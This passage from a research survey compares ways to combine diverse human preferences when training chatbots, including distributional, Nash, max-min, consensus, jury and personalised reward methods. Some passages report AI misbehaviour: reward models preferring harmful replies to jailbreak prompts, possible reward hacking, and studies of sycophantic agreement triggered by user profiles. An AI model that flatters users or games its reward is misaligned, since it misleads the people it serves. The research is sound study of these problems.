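How consistently raters choose one response over another may not reflect how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

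### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another gives probabilities for ten score levels. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the chosen reply's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected reply's.

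Ordinary comparisons can reveal a wide distribution of scores for a reply because they compare it with many different replies. A mediocre reply beats bad replies and loses to good ones. A reply that some raters love and others hate wins about half the time against good and bad replies alike, which only a wide distribution can explain.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. Pooling the halves should hide which criterion a rater used, but most prompts in the second half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which revealed the criterion. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot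 into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful reply.

| Training data and score used | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance, average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and variance, low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
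| Both, ten levels, average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten levels, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low end" is the score that a reply has only a 1% chance of falling below. Models that predicted a distribution did slightly worse than the ordinary model when their average was used. The improvement came only from using the low end, which reduced the number of harmful preferences from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25. The researchers didn't train a chatbot against these scores, so reward hacking might still undo the gain.

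Choosing replies by their low end guards against those that some raters find terrible, but it can also penalise replies that only some raters need. Suppose the mean-and-variance model somehow learned the true utilities of the mild majority and the strong minority. B would have a mean of 0.40, a standard deviation of 0.49 and a low end of −0.74. A would have a mean of 0.06, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a low end of −0.05. The cautious rule would choose A, and it could reject information about the Pell Grant for the same reason.

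The method may be more useful as a warning. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores the mean-and-variance model attributed to the text. The share was 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower combined share showed that something was missing, although the model had no input identifying what it was. In a talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, one of the paper's co-authors calls detection the method's main use. A wide range of scores should prompt developers to look at the data and record more of the hidden context.

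### What richer data would recover

Defenders of averaging can reply that the mean gets the 60/40 example right, since 0.40 is more than 0.06. The problem is the data, which record choices but not how much each one matters.

Numerical grades would recover how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict each rater's utility with squared-error loss learns the average utility, whatever the hidden context. In practice, raters may use the scale differently, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one reply with the other, and collected over 25,000 answers. The labelers reported that each item took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison.

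The researchers then trained one chatbot on the choices and another on the amounts. On unseen pairs, both favoured the preferred reply about equally often, at 51.1% and 51.6%. With each pair weighted by the amount offered, the chatbot trained on amounts scored 56.7%, compared with 52.8% for the other. It did worse on questions of style, so it had apparently given up minor improvements for major ones.

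That is good evidence that grades help a developer set priorities across prompts, which was the study's aim. It is weaker evidence about conflicts between people. Labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they named, and the researchers divided each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. This keeps someone who habitually names large sums from dominating, but it also assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

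Keeping rater identities would show who disagreed and whether they would do so again. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that raters can split 50–50 because they waver, because they form two camps with settled views, or because they have no preference and the form forces them to guess. Asking the same rater twice helps identify lasting disagreement, because people with settled views give the same answer again. Allowing "no preference" as an answer identifies those who would otherwise have guessed. The simulations used 512 ordinary labels per question as well as the repeated ones, so a developer could probably check only a small sample of pairs this thoroughly.

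Repeated questions can also recover average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repetitions needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average utility. Their proof assumes that each repetition is an independent choice and that the temperature is known. People may instead remember their first answer and repeat it. Existing data also contain few votes per user. The January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, averaged fewer than three.

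Knowing which rater gave each label also reduces the data needed to learn an individual's preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a small set of basic reward functions from many identified raters and treats each person as a weighted mixture of them. A few comparisons from a new rater are enough to estimate that person's weights. But *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that public preference datasets with several raters per item rarely keep each rater's labels. HelpSteer2, for example, publishes combined grades without identities.

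If raters gave reasons for their labels, developers could tell which criterion each label was based on. In the jailbreak experiment, knowing which labels concerned harmlessness was enough to train a model that preferred the harmful reply in only 3.7% of pairs, though it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Reasons can also reveal facts that the other raters missed. If a pharmacist gives a low grade to advice about a child's fever, the grade and the pharmacist's name show how strong the objection is and who made it, but the developer needs a note saying that the dose is wrong to know what to check.

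## The case for replacing the mean with another collective rule

A company that releases one chatbot needs a rule for how it answers each question, even when its users want different answers. Picking an answer at random is also a rule. People who take the third position accept that some rule is necessary, but object that developers rarely choose it on purpose. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that many machine learning systems already apply voting rules, often without anyone asking whether those rules are good.

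Developers can change the rule without noticing. Standard reward-model training ranks replies by Borda count. But to remove noise, many developers first replace the raters' separate choices on each pair with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by the number of majority contests they win. Suppose reply X beats each of three rivals by 51% to 49%, and one of those rivals, Y, beats the other two by 95% to 5%. Borda count puts Y first, while the Copeland rule puts X first.

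### How much average utility a rule can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare rules by a measure they call distortion. They put every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, give the training method unlimited comparisons, and divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the trained model delivers:

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

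A distortion of 1 means the method never loses anything, while a distortion of 3 means that in some population, users get only a third of what they could have had. As before, each user has a personal Bradley-Terry model with temperature $\beta$.

No method achieves a distortion of 1 if each user supplies one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

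when there are many possible replies. For large $\beta$ this is about $\beta/2$. To give a sense of scale, they suppose that a user comparing the worst possible reply with the best would pick the worst 1% of the time. That makes $\beta$ about 4.6 and the unavoidable distortion about 2.34.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 18.7% of users value reply A at 1 and all other replies at 0, while the remaining users value A at 0 and all other replies at 0.1. A minority user picks A over any other reply 99% of the time, and a majority user does so 38.7% of the time, so A is chosen in half of its comparisons. The other replies also split 50–50 against each other, because everyone is indifferent between them. Since every pair of replies splits evenly in the dataset, a method can find A only by luck. Yet A's average utility is 0.187, which is 2.3 times the 0.081 average of every other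 reply.

This again happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens. At this temperature, a preference of 0.01 shifts the chance of choosing a reply by about 0.0115, or 1.15 per unit of utility. A preference of a full unit shifts it by 0.49. Comparisons can therefore overstate weak preferences relative to strong ones by a factor of 1.15/0.49, or about 2.34.

Several comparisons per user might help, but only if the method looks for patterns in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the same bound still applies to any method that gives little weight to a reply that loses a majority vote against every other reply. Most reasonable voting rules, including Borda count, do this.

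### A game between two models

One method matches the bound exactly. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two replies together and estimates the chance that raters prefer one to the other. Training then becomes a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the chance that raters would prefer its reply. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could do better by changing its behaviour alone:

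$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the two models' policies, the probabilities with which they give each reply. The formula selects the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. Since both players have the same options, this equilibrium policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In practice, developers approximate this policy by training a model against versions of itself.

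If one reply beats every other reply by majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that reply. Sometimes no such reply exists, for example when most people prefer red to green, green to blue and blue to red. The equilibrium policy then randomises among the three. Voting theorists had studied this solution for decades as maximal lotteries. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained language models on such a cycle. The model trained with their lottery method named each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with RLHF always named the same, arbitrary colour.

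The guarantee on average utility follows in two steps. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against the policy that would be best for users. And the two slopes above limit how often a policy with low average utility can win. At a temperature of 4.6,

$$0 \le P(\text{Nash} \succ \text{best}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le 1.15\,U(\text{Nash}) - 0.49\,U(\text{best})$$

where $U$ is average utility. Rearranging gives $U(\text{best})/U(\text{Nash}) \le 2.34$, the same figure as the unavoidable loss. The argument also works when training limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, as long as the comparison is with the best policy inside that limit.

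Standard reward-model training has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on drift, its distortion is at most the square of the unavoidable distortion. At a temperature of 4.6, this upper bound is 5.5. For high temperatures $\beta$, Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which its distortion is about $\beta$, twice the unavoidable amount.

With a limit on drift, the loss can grow exponentially with the temperature. A version of their example at 4.6 has three replies:

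| | 95% of users | 5% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reply B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reply C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Suppose C appears in almost all the comparisons. B beats C 5.9% of the time, because a few people strongly prefer B, and A beats C 4.8% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks C first, B second and A last. That order does no harm if the language model can learn to write C. But if the starting model almost never writes C, the limit on drift keeps C rare, and training leads the model to write B rather than A. Users then get about a quarter of the utility that A would have given them. Nash learning would lead the model to write A instead, because 68% of direct choices between A and B favour A.

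Here most of the comparisons involved a reply that the starting model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad standard training can get when the comparisons match what the starting model writes, as they would if a developer asked raters to compare the model's own replies. If the developer pairs replies unevenly, so that some appear mainly against particular other replies, the distortion from standard training has no upper limit.

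These worst-case results concern average utility and include no guarantee for a minority. In the earlier 60/40 example, the mild majority's reply A wins narrowly at a temperature of 20, so Nash learning gives A every time, just as standard training does. Average utility is 0.06 instead of 0.40, lower by a factor of nearly seven, which is within the factor of ten that the guarantee allows at that temperature.

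### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give up on the average and try to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. They begin with what they call an impossibility result. Take the score that a group's own reward model gives to a language model trained for that group alone, and subtract the score it gives to a language model trained on everyone's pooled labels. The gap is at least

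$$c\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population, $\epsilon$ measures how far its preferences stand out from those of other groups, and $c$ depends on technical details such as the drift penalty. Small and unusual groups therefore have the largest guaranteed gap. The name promises rather more than the result delivers. If two groups want incompatible things, no single model can serve both as well as two separate models would, and that includes a model trained by the max-min rule.

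The method first sorts raters into groups without using demographic information. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that reward.

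The sorting stage requires a record of which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that finding the fairer of two replies takes more than one comparison per rater, and that two are enough under some conditions.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, an easy case because a review can be both. Pooled training produced long, positive reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones.

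The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the raters. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's only 42.0% of the time, worse than a coin toss. With equal groups, the figures were 66.8% and 70.4%. Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chatbots for three different pairs of groups. GPT-4 judged how often each chatbot's answers beat the original model's by the standards of the group that was the minority in the uneven data:

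| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, ten to one | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

The max-min chatbots also did slightly better than the ten-to-one chatbots by the majority's standards, so the majority lost nothing when the minority gained. But the max-min reward models appear to have trained on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fair comparison. The gains over that row are 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. With 50 test questions, 2 or 3 points is one or two questions. Most of the improvement over the top row could have come from balancing the data.

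The max-min rule also produces an odd result in the 60/40 example. Always giving A leaves the minority with nothing, and always giving B leaves the majority with nothing, so the rule mixes the two. The chatbot gives A 91% of the time, which leaves both groups with a utility of 0.09. Average utility is then also 0.09, down from the 0.40 that always giving B would provide. The majority gets its preferred answer so often because A is worth little to its members, who need it ten times as often as the minority needs B to reach the same utility. The majority's size has no effect, since the rule ignores how large each group is.

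The rule gives the most influence to whoever is hardest to please. If 1% of raters form a group that is satisfied only by abusive replies, they will be the worst-off group under any decent chatbot, and training will keep moving the model towards their preferences. A developer can exclude such a group, but is then deciding whose dissatisfaction counts.

Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores, so the group with the lowest score may just be the one whose reward model uses a lower zero. Applying the rule therefore requires first choosing how to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and that choice can change which group counts as worst off.

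### Multiplying agreement across groups

Group-aware consensus avoids the problem of scale by counting only who agrees. It comes from Polis, an online platform where people submit statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Polis sorts the participants into groups with similar voting records and then multiplies the groups' agreement rates:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

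Here $s$ is a statement and $g$ runs over the groups. Suppose one group has 90% of the participants and the other has 10%:

| | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Pooled agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 10% | 0.865 | 0.095 |
| Statement 2 | 75% | 70% | 0.745 | 0.525 |

Pooling ranks statement 1 first, while the product ranks statement 2 first by a wide margin. If a group unanimously rejects a statement, the statement's score under the product is zero, however small the group is. To keep a handful of early votes from having that effect, The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, suggests adding 1 to the number of agreements in each group and 2 to the number of votes. A group that hasn't voted then counts as 50% in agreement, and a group with three votes against counts as 20%.

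In 2023, Anthropic tried the rule on its constitution, the written principles that guide its Claude models. In Constitutional AI, its training method, an AI grader compares two replies and chooses the one that better fits a given principle. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed and voted on principles through Polis. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and Polis sorted participants into two opinion groups. The researchers took statements in descending order of group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723.

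That threshold is demanding. If both groups agree equally, about 85% of each has to agree, and if one group is unanimous, 72.3% of the other still has to. Both statements in the table would fail. Used this way, the product works much like a consensus filter. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the project, lists two conflicting statements that failed. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. A model still has to respond when a user raises such a question, and the public's constitution gives it less guidance where people disagreed.

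The researchers trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two scored about the same on general knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially for disability, perhaps because the public had asked for responses that suit people with disabilities. It matched the survey answers of every American political group slightly less well, by 2 to 3 points, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

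This comparison does not test group-aware consensus itself, because the two models differed in who wrote their principles and no third model was trained on the statements with the highest overall agreement. Since most statements had broad support, ranking them by overall agreement might have produced much the same list as group-aware consensus did.

The product also depends heavily on how Polis draws the groups, because the rule protects only minorities that form a group of their own. Suppose wheelchair users make up 5% of each of two groups, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Each group's agreement rate is 95%, so the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily.

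Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise Polis for relying on a single division into groups, and show that multiplying the groups' approval rates can favour uneven support. Suppose a population is split into groups of 70 and 30 people, and 60 people in total approve a statement. If 60% of each group approves, the product is 0.36. If everyone in the small group approves but only 43% of the large group does, the product is 0.43. Remesh, another platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which would favour the even support.

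Their alternative scores a statement once for each of the other statements, dividing participants into those who approve of that other statement and those who don't, and then takes the mean of these scores. In tests on French election data and on Polis votes, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method. Missing votes are normal, since Anthropic's participants voted on an average of 34 statements each. But because the final step is itself a mean, if only two statements in 200 separate wheelchair users from everyone else, those two divisions supply 1% of the score.

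### Raters who misreport their preferences

Rules that let a small group block an outcome also let it do so dishonestly. If a tenth of the participants agree to vote against everything, Polis will probably place them in a group of their own. A statement that everyone else supports would still have 90% pooled agreement, but the product of the groups' agreement rates would be close to zero.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study when raters can gain by lying. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. Neither max-min training nor maximising average utility is strategyproof. When the method maximises average utility, one rater who disagrees with all the others can push average utility almost to zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature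 of the replies that nobody cares about. The paper doesn't prove an equally severe result for max-min.

Complete protection against strategic rating can greatly reduce average utility. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. If the method follows one rater out of ten, and that rater loves a reply that is worthless to the other nine, average utility may be a tenth of what it could have been. If the method always chooses between the same two options, both may be worthless to nearly everyone.

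Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that leaves raters little to gain from lying. It estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature of a reply, then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters weight brevity at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean and the median are both 0.3. If the last rater claims a weight of 10, the mean jumps to 2.2, but the median stays at 0.3. That rater can move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.3, which lowers it further from the rater's true weight of 0.5. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method compares models by their worst result across all the medians that fit the data, and chooses the model whose worst result is best.

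For $k$ raters, $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the amount a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The upper bound on the loss of average utility has two parts, one proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and the other to $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons per rater to keep the second part constant. Few datasets have that many labels per person. The proof also assumes that a reply's value is a weighted sum of known features and that a model can adjust each feature independently, but real features often conflict, as brevity and detail do.

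The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly raters feel, but this also prevents honest raters from having more influence when they feel strongly. Suppose 60% of raters give information about the Pell Grant a weight of −0.1 because it mildly bores them, and 40% give it a weight of 1 because they need it. The mean weight is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so a chatbot trained on the mean would include the information and one trained on the median would leave it out. A developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the 40% need the grant or are pretending to, and one who worries more about manipulation than about neglecting real needs will choose the median.

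## The case for keeping judgments separate

Using the mean or the median can lead to opposite decisions about whether a chatbot should describe the Pell Grant, but the chatbot need not give every student the same advice. It could describe the grant to students who need it and skip it for the rest. This is the appeal of the fourth position, keeping judgments separate. Distributional preference learning already keeps the spread of scores, but not the separate opinions behind it. Other methods keep the opinions too, and differ mainly in when they combine them.

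### One output per rater

The smallest change is to take the majority vote after training instead of before it. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labeled as hate speech or not by about three of 18 raters. They gave BERT 18 small output layers, one per rater. Each layer learns from its rater's labels, while the network beneath them is shared and learns from everyone's. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 raters' labels and returns the majority label.

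They compared this model with one trained on majority labels and with 18 completely separate models. In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that most of the actual raters called hateful, recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
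| 18 separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared network, 18 outputs | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Voting later probably helps because a majority label depends on which three people happened to see the post. Two posts with the same slur can get opposite labels, even if every rater is consistent. But the model with 18 outputs found only 60% of the hate speech, instead of 69%. To catch more, a platform could flag a post when the model predicts that at least six of the 18 raters would object, and it could change that threshold without retraining. The predicted split also matched real disagreement better than standard confidence measures did, which helps a platform decide which posts a human moderator should read.

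The method needs plenty of labels from each rater. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, some of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and the method beat majority labels on only two of six emotions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that modelling clusters of raters who agree works better than majority labels or one model per rater, and uses fewer resources than one model per rater.

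### Choosing the jury

Even when a model predicts each rater's vote separately, a majority rule lets 18 votes override the two raters who noticed something. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore ask the developer to specify whose judgments count and in what proportion. Their data came from 17,280 people, who graded the toxicity of 107,620 online comments from 0 to 4 and gave details such as their gender, race and politics. The model stores a numerical profile of each rater and group, as a film recommendation service does for its viewers, and combines these profiles with a comment's text to predict each person's grade.

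The developer describes who should fill 12 jury seats, for example six women and six men. The software then draws 100 juries of raters who match the description, predicts each juror's grade, takes the mean within each jury and returns the median jury's result. It also shows how many juries would reach a different verdict, and the smallest change of seats that would reverse the verdict. A mean of 1 or more counts as toxic, so three jurors who give a 4 can outweigh nine who give a 0.

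On new comments, the predicted grades were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's mix of raters, and they changed 13.6% of verdicts on average, mostly on comments that divided raters more than usual. The experiment shows that the choice of raters matters, but not whether the new verdicts were better, because there was no independent standard to check them against.

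A developer can also abuse the method. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the jury's composition. Still, the annotators of an ordinary dataset also act as a jury, in this case one that is 74% White, and usually nobody chose its composition.

### Reward models that split as the raters do

Jury learning produces a verdict on a finished text, whereas a chatbot has to write one. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose storing several reward models, each with a weight, and training a separate language model on each. The set is pairwise calibrated if its members split as the raters do. When 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score A higher:

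$$\hat{p}(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \, \mathbf{1}[r_j(A) > r_j(B)]$$

$\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model $j$, and the bracket is 1 if that model scores A higher and 0 otherwise. The calibration error is the mean squared difference between $\hat{p}$ and the raters' actual split.

The set of reward models can be small. Suppose each of $k$ equally weighted models copied one randomly chosen rater. On a pair where a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the share of models that rank A higher would estimate $p$ with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, even for a population of millions.

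A set of reward models may still leave out small minorities. If 5% of raters dissent and every reward model sides with the other 95%, the squared error is only 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can delete the reward models that disagree most with the population without losing much calibration. They present this as a way to guard against extreme views, but it could equally remove the view of the few people who know how a blind person holds a cane.

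A developer can use the resulting language models in three ways: show the user several answers or a merged one, pick the model that fits the user's stated preference, or draw a model at random in proportion to the weights. The random draw suits story-writing better than medicine, since one answer in 20 would come from a view with 5% of the weight.

The researchers tested the idea on four datasets with sets of up to eight reward models, each trained on the error left by the earlier ones. Two to four were enough to beat the best possible single reward model, and the gains tapered off at around six. The single model was fairly easy to beat because only the ranking counts, so it always predicts a unanimous preference, and on a pair with a 60–40 split its squared error is at least 0.16. The researchers compared how the reward models ranked replies but didn't train language models against them.

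Training compute and storage grow in proportion to the number of models. The method needs data on how the raters split on each pair, but it doesn't need to identify them. But since different populations can produce the same splits, one of the reward models may represent a combination of opinions that no actual person holds.

### Mixing objectives on request

Rewarded soups, an earlier method from the lead researcher behind WARM, separate objectives instead of people. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one copy of a language model for each reward, all from the same starting point, and store the copies. When a user asks for a particular trade-off, the developer averages their weights:

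$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters trained on reward $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the importance the user gives to that reward. Two training runs are thus enough for every trade-off between two rewards. The usual alternative requires a new training run for each trade-off, using a weighted sum of the rewards.

In one experiment, two 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models were trained to summarise news, one rewarded for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. Mixtures of the two models' weights scored above the straight line between the two specialists and covered almost the same range of trade-offs as many separate training runs. On a measure of the remaining shortfall, where lower is better, the mixtures scored 0.367 and the separate runs 0.340. On Reddit posts, the mixtures did slightly better, scoring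 1.176 against 1.186.

More recent tests are less favorable to merging. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) found that merging came closest on average to models trained directly for a given trade-off between reward and harmlessness, but fell well short on reward when harmlessness had only a tenth of the weight. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) shows that the best mixture depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for equal parts helpfulness and caution may want more help with a recipe and more caution with a drug. Choosing the best mixture for each prompt, instead of using the stated weights, raised the combined score by 1.5% in one setting and 19% in another. The mixture can also do badly on every objective if the specialists differ too much, according to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025). Sending each prompt to one specialist teacher avoids mixing the specialists.

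A soup also doesn't change how each reward combines raters' judgments. If raters disagree about what counts as harmless, the harmlessness reward still averages their judgments, and the user's slider only sets the weight of that average.

### A reward model for each person

Personal reward models never combine judgments across people. The simplest version stores one reward model per user and either scores candidate replies with it or trains a language model against it. A version that needs fewer resources stores one shared reward model and a short list of numbers describing each user.

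*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets by how well they predicted each user's choices. The shared model with user descriptions did best, beating separate models by up to 6%. But one dataset contained a user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences, the shared model captured them only in part, and the pooled reward model did not capture them, so borrowing other people's data improves predictions on average but worsens them for the person least like the others.

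On Reddit summaries, where the five raters mostly agreed, personal models hardly helped. The large gains came from the two datasets with artificial users, one of which used eight existing reward models in place of people. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that published findings conflict, and that ordinary models often match or beat personalised ones. Bigger reward models don't solve the problem either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests predictions of individual users' preferences, a model with 20 billion parameters did worse than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three subject areas.

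When raters' tastes conflict, separate reward models can predict their choices better than one pooled model. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise replies, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. One pooled reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three clusters predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The researchers built the conflict into the data and trained no language model on the rewards, so the results don't show how much real users would gain.

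### The argument for going all the way

Gârbacea (2026) makes the most ambitious case in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, any single style will disappoint some of them, and a better voting rule only changes which people are disappointed. When a reply affects only the person who asked for it, giving someone else a different reply doesn't make that person worse off. Personalisation can therefore help the minority without taking anything from the majority, which none of the collective rules can guarantee.

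The losses also add up across questions of taste. Suppose users split 60–40 on directness, on length and on formality, and the three splits are independent. A chatbot that follows the majority on each question suits only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of its users on all three, and the other 78% are in the minority on at least one.

Gârbacea responds to the claim that current chatbots satisfy most people by arguing that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that overall satisfaction hides the groups the chatbot serves badly. She also argues that pooling is not neutral because it pushes everyone towards the same norms, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on a contested question.

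The case for keeping judgments separate is strongest for style. Even there, the benefit is partly convenience, because users can often just ask for a shorter answer. The case is harder to make for values and beliefs, where serving a preference may harm the person who holds it.

### Data, privacy and flattery

Few people will label thousands of replies for their own chatbot. Dong and colleagues found that a method designed to learn from few examples needed 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user to come close to reward models trained on about 100,000. However, the users were artificial and perfectly consistent, while real people contradict themselves. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that scarce, narrow feedback also makes reward hacking more likely. The computing requirements look more manageable, as Gârbacea points to a system that serves thousands of small per-user add-ons from a single graphics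 processor.

Privacy is a harder problem, because separate judgments are personal data. A jury with seats for gay raters requires a record of who is gay, and Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover that information from the model. Even preferences that look harmless can reveal someone's health or politics. Developers can store less data, train on the user's own device and let people delete their profiles, but each deletion makes it harder to tell a settled view from a mistake. Pairwise calibrated sets of reward models partly avoid this tradeoff, because they need only the share of raters who preferred each response in a pair.

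A model given information about its user may also tell that user what they want to hear. For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages in which invented users make claims that a good reply should often question. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Across the 14 models tested, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

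*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that only 5.5% of flattering replies were specific to a small share of profiles. Most questions that drew flattery did so for most personas. This is slightly at odds with the weak effect of mismatched profiles, but it suggests that much of the problem is a general tendency to agree.

Defenders reply that adapting to people doesn't require agreeing with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) argues that a model can consider how users see themselves and still offer criticism, and it found that some models didn't become more agreeable. Pooled data can contain flattery too. In two of the three human preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, people preferred the more agreeable reply 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, although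 agreement was often appropriate in those cases.

Both sets of experiments on profiles put the profiles in the prompt. A personal reward model could be worse, because if a user consistently picks the reply that agrees with them, an accurate model will learn to reward agreement.

### Groups that disagree internally

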